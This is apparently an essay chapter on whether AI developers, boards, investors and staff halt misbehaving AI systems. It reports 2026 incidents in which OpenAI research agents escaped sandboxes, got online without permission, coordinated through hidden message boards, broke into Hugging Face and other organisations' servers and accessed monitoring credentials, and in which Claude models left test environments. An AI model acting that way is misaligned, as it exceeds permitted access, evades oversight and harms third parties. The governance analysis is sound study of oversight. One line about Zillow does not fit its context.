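The companies that develop the most capable AI models oversee systems that can write software, look for security flaws and work for days without help. These companies' income depends on each new model being better than the last. In 2026 the two best known, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), both discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Until then, people could only guess how managers would respond to such evidence.

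### Two predictions

Many people expected managers to halt a model they caught misbehaving, and the companies encouraged this belief. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2026 that "we always said we would take action" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

Others expected managers to keep the model running. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubted in a 2024 post that catching an AI system trying to escape would persuade its developer to slow down or withdraw it. He reasoned that the company would have competitors and that its staff could disagree about what the evidence meant, since a single attempt might be a fluke or the result of a badly designed test.

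Both obstacles fit the stopping rule. Doubt about the evidence lowers p, the manager's estimate of the chance of a serious fault, and competition raises C, the cost of stopping. Competition can also weaken the case for stopping in another way. The rule pH > C assumes that stopping the system prevents the harm. If a rival would cause a share q of that harm anyway, stopping is right only when:

p(1 − q)H > C

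If rivals would cause 80% of the harm anyway, the 5% threshold in the earlier example rises to 25%.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the new version removed the promise to pause development. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

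A promise to stop a system under set conditions limits what managers can do later, when they have more to lose by stopping. Without one, they can judge each case on its merits, but wanting to launch a product gives them a reason not to stop.

The argument about rivals is stronger for some decisions than others. A competitor may train a dangerous model whatever Anthropic does, so q could be high for a decision about training. But if a company's own models are attacking someone's servers, the company can end the attack by switching them off, so q is close to zero and competition is no reason to wait.

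### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Most were supposed to work separately, and many had no permission to use the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got online anyway and left messages for each other in a shared internal system.

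In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw others reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared system. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked the routes it knew about and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again.

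The agents were taking a test that required them to break into software. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and eventually ran their own code on 41 of its servers.

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff began to stop the test runs that day. They linked the runs to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, and OpenAI announced the link on 21 July, nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw agents breaking the rules.

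The decision on 27 June comes closest to what Shlegeris feared, because the staff had evidence of misbehaviour and let the test continue. But it is weak evidence about how a stake affects oversight, because an on-call engineer probably gains very little from one test and may have taken the messages for a harmless quirk. After that, the main failure was that leaders lacked information. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. They were responding to a crash, and no one had presented the earlier rule-breaking to them as a serious problem.

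OpenAI already had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but it did not run that software on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate after improving the software with what it had learned from the incident, so the original version might have done worse.

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it had a selfish reason to act, because the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own network and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. Zillow, too, was being hurt by a fault it had the power to end.

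### The August pause

After the incident, OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited version of this work fairly quickly and reviewed the rest case by case, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It also quarantined the research model that had done most of the damage.

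The larger step was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model receives rewards for good results. OpenAI applied the pause to its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs and tests continued (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

OpenAI had another reason to slow down. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the intrusion, might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. It delayed Astra and told the White House. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The breach and the conclusion about Astra came within three weeks of each other, so nobody outside the company can say whether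 Astra alone would have led to a pause.

OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. The new monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety.

OpenAI paused alone, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down, and while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A strict version of the second prediction, that competition makes any pause impossible, is therefore wrong. But OpenAI did not fall far behind. On 26 August it wrote that its largest run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) disclosed on 1 September that the run had restarted on 28 August. AFP reported that the first customers began receiving Astra on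 3 September.

The most useful change may be a new rule that OpenAI's safety, security and research teams must pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June, on-call staff let a test continue after a genuine alert. The new rule would have required them to pause it if the alert had counted as severe. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can halt a run and who can approve its restart. The people applying the rules still work for OpenAI, but they no longer need to prove that an activity is dangerous before they stop it.

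### Anthropic finds intrusions in its old tests

In July and August, Anthropic reviewed the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had left the test environment and reached real companies' servers. An outside partner had misconfigured the environments. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that two of the companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) dates the tests back to April, so up to three months passed before Anthropic found out.

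In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability.

Anthropic looked for these cases and warned the victims, who might otherwise never have known. That is better than the Post Office did with Horizon. But nobody at Anthropic saw an intrusion in progress, so it is unknown whether its managers would have stopped one. About two weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down. That position is compatible with halting some tests, which is a much smaller step than slowing the development of new models.

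### September at OpenAI

OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' past activity. In August it learned that they had gained access to a Medicare portal, and it reported this on 10 September, at least ten days later. This delay was in disclosure, so it is weak evidence of how quickly anyone stopped the agents, but it still matters because an organisation can't check for damage from an intrusion it hasn't heard about. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

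On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the training and said it would not restart the run. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, while ChatGPT and the service for business customers kept running.

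This response was much faster than the one in the summer. OpenAI had new monitoring by then, and described the escape as less serious than the earlier incidents. Abandoning the run was also a sacrifice, since OpenAI could have argued that its reward system already penalised such escapes and that more training would fix the problem.

The reason for the wider pause is less clear. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to the discovery that agents had probed government websites, which became public around the time OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. But OpenAI later said the pause had lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which would mean it began on 20 September, before the probing became public.

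Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is the strongest case for the first prediction, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and gave up a product that it had planned to sell within weeks. However, the company was under intense public scrutiny at the time, and a new scandal would have been unusually damaging. In the stopping rule, scrutiny raises h, the share of the harm that falls on the manager herself.

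Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders. OpenAI denies this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, colleagues who believe the researchers will now expect a larger penalty for raising the alarm. The three wrote that their dismissal was already discouraging colleagues.

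### What had resumed by December

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found ways out of their restricted environments and onto the internet, and the company fixed the weaknesses they had used. OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

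It disclosed the restart on 23 October. In the three weeks before that, outsiders had good reason to think training was still paused. A pause that a company can end without telling anyone gives the public very little assurance, even if the company has good reasons for ending it.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use, about seven weeks after the reports that it had shelved GPT-6.1. The next day it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which refers to the training pauses and says the company delayed GPT-6.1 to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Running the same tests on both versions would show whether the new model keeps to its limits more reliably.

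On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to help build later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. It also reports that Anthropic had postponed the full internal use of one model and suspended public releases of new frontier models.

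The delay is more impressive because it came after Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and the share price had fallen below its starting level. But Amodei himself had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days between finishing a model and using it to build the next, and UNN attributes the shorter delay to pressure from investors and competitors. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continue at Anthropic, which Amodei acknowledges will make up for some of the lost time.

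According to Exame, employees of both companies told Axios in November that some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public. But withholding a model from customers is a limited intervention, because a model can cause harm without being released. OpenAI had never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Two readings of the same year

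| Case | Who noticed | Time before it was stopped | What stopped | For how long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | OpenAI staff in May, Hugging Face in July | Nearly eight weeks from the first sighting | Test runs, then some training and internal use | Two weeks for most of the training, until 28 August for the largest run | On-call staff let it continue in June; OpenAI stopped it in July |
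| Anthropic's escaped tests | Anthropic, from old records | Up to three months before discovery | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| Escape on 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring software | Alert within 15 minutes | The run itself, then work on the most capable models | The run for good, the rest for 11 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, in its own tests | Before release | The October release | GPT-6.2 followed in November | OpenAI |
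| Anthropic's next model | No incident | Does not apply | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Anthropic; Amodei announced it |

The companies mostly describe these decisions as their own without naming who made them, so it is hard to tell whether the people who stopped a system had more or less at stake than those who wanted to keep it, or what part the boards played.

On the favourable reading, managers intervene when they know about a problem. They gave up training time and a product launch while competitors were close behind. Public pressure can't explain all of these decisions. OpenAI began stopping its test runs on 19 July, a day before it knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In another July post, OpenAI described a model built for long tasks that often looked for ways around its restrictions, where earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. The company had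 paused internal use of the model before telling the public.

On an unfavourable reading, managers act late and briefly, and take their largest steps only after outsiders have found out about a problem. OpenAI's August pause followed Hugging Face's disclosure. Most of what OpenAI stopped was research, and it reported no effect on the availability of its products. Those products included GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the intrusion. Shlegeris had asked whether a developer would slow down or withdraw its system, and OpenAI slowed down but did not withdraw Sol.

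That may have been the right decision. OpenAI found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. If this holds for ordinary customers, withdrawing the model would have given up a lot for little benefit.

The length of a pause is also poor evidence for either reading. An 11-day pause is long enough if engineers need 11 days to repair the fault, but reckless if they need three months. It matters more whether the company set conditions for restarting before the pause began to hurt it, and whether it met them. Evidence that someone refused a restart because a condition was not met would support the favourable reading much better than a longer pause would.

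As with the public bodies, the best evidence would be a complete record of serious alerts. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. For each case, the record would show when an employee first saw a sign of the activity, what that employee did, and whether anyone outside had already complained. If staff stopped the activity promptly and on their own initiative in most cases, the decision of 27 June was an exception. If they usually let it continue, the July intrusion was unusual only in that someone else caught it.

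The companies hold these records and choose what to publish. Some may become public through legal proceedings, as the Post Office's did. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states have asked it to preserve its documents.

Managers would face a harder test if only their company knew of a serious fault in a profitable product that customers already used, and a rival was about to launch something better. No case on the public record from 2026 is quite like this. Anthropic faces a milder test in January, when it must decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if they are not, and the company's shareholders can now see how each extra week affects the share price.

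## Whether boards, investors and shareholding staff intervene

In January, Anthropic will decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start pretraining. Its board could overrule its managers, its shareholders could sell, and its researchers could refuse to do the work. Most of these people own shares, and a longer delay could cost them money. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, but investors and staff forced them to take him back within five days.

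### What each group can do

Directors have the strongest formal powers. They appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve large spending, and can order managers to delay a product. But they usually meet only a few times a year and rely on those managers for information. After the two 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors, alleging that no board committee had the job of monitoring aircraft safety. A Delaware judge let the main claim go ahead in 2021, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. Boeing's board did not dismiss the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, until December 2019, nine months after the second crash.

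Investors can vote, sell their shares or refuse to provide more money. Most shareholder proposals in the United States are advisory, so a board can ignore one that passes. Selling shares takes no money from the company, because another investor buys them. But if the sales lower the share price, they hurt managers who own shares and make it more expensive for the company to raise money later.

Investors' refusal to provide new money works best against a company that is running out of it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's prospectus, puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion before its public share sale. The sale raised about $79 billion more. But Anthropic has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing power, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Investors therefore have little leverage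 over Anthropic this winter but could have a great deal in a few years, when it may need their money to meet those commitments.

Staff can object, refuse a task or leave. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google did not renew the contract. Staff clearly stopped the company's work on the project, but the contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue, so employees who owned shares lost almost nothing by opposing it.

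### Whether scandals make investors act

One argument for relying on investors is that they lose money when a scandal lowers a company's value. An investor who owns 5% of a company bears 5% of its losses from a faulty system and 5% of the cost of stopping it. Because these percentages are equal, the investor has the right threshold in the stopping rule. On this argument, investors should be better overseers than the manager who waits for an 80% chance of a fault.

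The argument works only for harm that the company pays for. If the company ends up paying a fraction s of the harm, its investors gain from stopping the system when:

p > C/(sH)

In the earlier example, a fault would do $100 million of harm and stopping would cost $5 million. If lawsuits and lost customers made the company pay for all of the harm, investors would want to stop at a 5% chance of a fault. If the company paid for a fifth of the harm, they would want to stop only at a 25% chance, and if it paid for 5% of the harm or less, they would never gain by stopping. A health insurer whose patients rarely appeal is close to the last case.

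Investors also have to know about the fault. Boeing's share price reached a record high on 1 March 2019, four months after the Lion Air crash and nine days before the second crash. Investors knew about the first crash, but they had not seen the regulator's estimate of how many more could follow. They sold heavily after the second crash, too late to protect the passengers on either flight. Fear of a similar fall in the share price might make managers more careful with the next aircraft.

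Many pension and index funds own a small part of almost every listed company, so they bear part of the harm when one company's gains come at the expense of others. Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company, and one of them earns an extra $100 million from a faulty system that costs the others $300 million. The fund gains $5 million from the first company and loses $15 million on the rest, so it should want the system stopped.

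But if the victims are welfare claimants or patients, their losses mostly don't appear in the fund's accounts, and the fund is $5 million better off. The fund's manager has even less reason to act. If it charges 0.05% of assets a year, saving the fund a net $10 million raises its annual fee by $5,000, which would barely pay for a few days of an analyst's time.

The largest managers' voting records fit this calculation. In the 2024 season, Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals at American companies, and BlackRock supported about 4% of those it considered. This category includes most proposals about AI. Both managers said that many proposals were too prescriptive or asked for things that companies already did. That may be true of many of them, but a manager that supports none puts little pressure on companies.

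### Shareholder votes at technology companies

Amazon's shareholders had an unusually direct chance to intervene in May 2019. One proposal asked the company to stop selling its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to governments unless the board concluded that it did not contribute to rights violations. It received 2.4% of the vote. Another, which asked only for an independent study of the risks, received 27.5%. Amazon suspended police use of the software a year later, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. Public anger explains that decision better than a vote the campaigners had lost heavily.

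Requests for information have also done better at other companies. In February 2024, 37.5% of votes at Apple supported a proposal for a report on how the company used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. The proposal failed, but a company may still change its practice after a vote that close. In 2025 the shareholders of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rejected every proposal from outside investors, including requests for more oversight of the data those companies use in AI.

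Founder control makes such results hard to interpret. If a founder holds 60% of the votes and opposes a proposal that half of the other votes support, the proposal is reported as having only 20% support. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns less than 15% of the company but controls more than half of its votes, so no proposal can pass without him. But the proposals also lost at Apple and Amazon, where nobody has a majority.

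Anthropic's founders took similar control when the company went public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven co-founders hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each founder still in the group has one vote on how to use it. Investors who bought ordinary shares have the other 49.9%. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, Anthropic told investors that the founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own.

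This protects Anthropic both from shareholders who might vote to release models faster and from those who might vote to slow down. The founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake that The Korea Times valued at nearly $150 billion at the price of the first sale. A 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them roughly $2 billion. They have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal loss, but a founder who cares about the charities she plans to support would still want the price to stay high.

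### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a commercial company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money. The board's duty was to humanity, and OpenAI warned investors that they might never see a return. The board should therefore have been able to withstand commercial pressure as well as any board could.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, its chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three did not work there or own shares in it: Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

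#### Why the board acted

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Their public statement said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave staff and investors no examples.

Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors lacked the information they needed to oversee the company, including its models.

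More came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had fallen out with Altman. In sworn testimony in October 2025, Sutskever said that, at the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever conceded that he had relied partly on second-hand accounts, and called the board inexperienced and its process rushed. Musk lost because he had sued too late, and his lawyer planned to appeal, according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026).

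The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal and reported in March 2024. It found that the directors dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not over product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that they had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. The directors who commissioned the review had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so they had a reason to welcome its conclusion.

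#### How investors and staff reversed it

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but heard of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. It had no board seat or vote, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power, had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, and could afford to hire all of the company's staff. Other investors, including the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, also pressed for Altman's return.

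On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear as the new interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

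Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as new directors.

The staff had a lot of money at stake. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company would have been worth far less without Altman or most of its researchers. The purchase went ahead after his return. Many employees also admired Altman, and the board had dismissed him without giving a reason. The letter doesn't show who signed out of loyalty and who signed for money, so nobody can say how much the shares mattered. Fewer employees might have signed if the board had explained its decision more fully.

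The directors' commitment to OpenAI's mission made the threat more effective. Sutskever testified that executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that Toner replied this could be consistent with the mission. Her answer appalled many people, but a board that can never accept losing the company cannot credibly resist its staff's threat to leave. Microsoft's offer weakened her position, though. If the same people would have built the same models at Microsoft, then q, the share of the harm that would happen anyway, was high, and letting OpenAI collapse would have prevented little of it.

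The directors never tried to stop a model, so the crisis is only indirect evidence about oversight of AI systems. But a board that could not replace one executive would probably have struggled to withdraw a product the whole company depended on. Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had lost their seats in the dispute, so they knew it first-hand but also had a reason to blame the structure instead of their own handling of it.

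### OpenAI's board and safety committee since then

In September 2024, OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the power to delay a model's release until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. Altman had sat on an earlier version of the committee, which could only make recommendations. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

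OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the commercial company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The safety committee belongs to the foundation. At the start, the two boards had almost the same members, so the people meant to restrain the company were also running it.

The reorganisation also gave the nonprofit a larger and more visible financial stake. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. At that price, a 10% fall would cost the foundation around $20 billion that it could otherwise have spent on charitable work. A director who owns no shares could therefore have an unselfish reason to hesitate before delaying a model.

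If Paul Christiano hesitates to intervene, lack of concern seems unlikely to be the reason. He worked on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021 and joined the foundation's board and the safety committee in September 2026. A day after his appointment, he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

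Christiano's appointment puts someone who understands the technology and openly distrusts the company's progress on the committee that can delay a release. But he is only one member, and he attends the commercial company's board as a non-voting observer. He himself said that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

By that standard, the committee has little to show yet. It may have demanded, agreed to or only later heard about OpenAI's pauses in 2026 and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. A published statement that it had refused a release managers wanted would show that its power is real.

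OpenAI may also soon have public shareholders. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, but said that some of its plans would be easier as a private company. Altman said in September that it had delayed the listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The delay means OpenAI has no daily share price while it repairs its safeguards, but its private investors and staff still have a stake in how quickly it does so.

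### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up a different defence in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the company's directors. The trust is meant to have five members, who elect their own successors. Anthropic pays them but gives them no shares of their own. The single special share they hold together has no economic value, so they gain nothing when the company's value rises. Their personal financial stake is much smaller than that of anyone else with power over Anthropic.

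NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can only elect and remove directors, who could then stop a model or dismiss Amodei. The trust's directors are supposed to fill four of Anthropic's seven board seats.

In practice, that majority has been less secure. The pseudonymous author loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in October. Jay Kreps had resigned from it in May, and the trustees had not yet replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela. Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. During those months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted him in a safety dispute, though the trustees could have changed that by filling the seat.

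The rules adopted for the listing also give the founders some influence over the fourth seat. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The fourth director could cast the deciding vote whenever the trust and the founders disagree.

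NPR reports that the founders can also get rid of the trust if all seven of them and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights agree. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust with the employees' support. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that if the trustees wanted to hold back a model for a few more months of tests, the founders and employees could unite against them and "neutralize their control rights".

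The need for unanimity protects the trust, because one founder who sided with the trustees could save it. But the threat could work without being carried out, because trustees who expect to lose a fight may choose directors whom the founders like, or give way before the disagreement becomes public. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had stronger formal powers than these trustees and still lost to an alliance of managers, investors and staff.

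Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, called the trust innovative in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), but criticised its "near-total opacity" and its one-year terms. A trustee who needs her colleagues to re-elect her every year has less security than a judge or a central banker. The prospectus, which came out after they wrote, has made the founders' powers much clearer.

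The trustees' expertise also matters, because trustees who cannot judge a technical dispute may have to accept the managers' view of it, even if they have little or no money at stake. In October the trustees added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

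The trustees have used their power to elect directors, but they have not publicly removed one or opposed the founders. The closest thing to evidence that they restrain the company is the delayed release of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic limited to selected partners in April 2026 because it was so good at finding software flaws. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped delay the release at a time when the company felt it was ahead. That shows the trust can support a cautious decision the founders already favour. A case in which the trustees opposed a release the founders wanted would be much more informative.

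Anthropic's legal form is one more defence. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary company's duty. Musk offered so much that, in Gadinis's view, ordinary directors would have breached their duty by refusing, whatever they thought he would do with the site. Directors of a public benefit corporation may consider doubts about a buyer's plans. The form lets them put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, so a person harmed by a model cannot sue the board for breaching this duty.

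### The committees in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump. Each company promised to set up an independent committee, within its board or alongside it, to oversee its auditors and AI safety teams, according to Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026). The companies also agreed to bring in outside auditors and to monitor their models during training and use.

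A committee like this could have helped OpenAI in the summer, when early warnings about its agents did not reach the company's leaders. A safety team that reported straight to directors would have had another way to pass on the warnings. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and a committee that oversaw auditors and safety teams without the power to stop a model would depend on the rest of the board to act.

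At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any other director. Even a committee member who was honest, well informed and owned no shares would keep their seat only as long as he wanted them to.

The table compares the four bodies.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can stop | Use of the power so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Its current directors | It can replace the commercial company's directors | Dismissed Altman in 2023, reversed in five days |
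| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit board | It can delay a release | No delay that OpenAI has publicly attributed to it |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its current trustees | Nothing directly; it elects and removes directors | Has elected directors, but has not publicly removed one |
| Committees under the White House accord | Each company | No specific power to stop a model | Too recent to judge |

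### Staff who own shares

AI developers pay employees partly in shares that usually vest (are earned in stages) over several years. An employee who leaves early gives up any unvested shares. She normally keeps the rest and can then criticise the company without losing them, though her criticism could lower their price.

In May 2024 the news site *Vox* revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. The agreement also barred them from mentioning its existence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

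In the stopping rule, that sum is r, the penalty for raising the alarm. Few people would pay it to publish a concern that might be mistaken. Outsiders also could not tell whether former employees were quiet because they were satisfied or because they had signed. After the report, Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to vested shares, although his signature was on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. It dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

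Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, gave up money without any such clause when he resigned on 8 September 2026. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. He said that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". A warning is more believable when it costs the speaker a lot of money, though it can still be wrong. But when people like Coxon leave, the company loses employees who might have objected to the next model from the inside, and those who stay are on average less worried or more attached to their shares.

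The sums have since become very large. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, or roughly $16 million if the total includes the founders' shares. Early employees will have far more than recent ones. If delaying a model cut the share price by 5%, the average employee would lose roughly $800,000 to $2.2 million. Tallarita told NPR that such stakes could affect how staff approach safety decisions.

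Wealth can also make people more independent. An employee with $10 million in the bank can risk dismissal more easily than one with a mortgage and no savings. But that independence depends on how much of her money is still in the company. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so they still held at least 90% when Amodei announced the January delay eleven days later.

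## Who counts as an independent overseer

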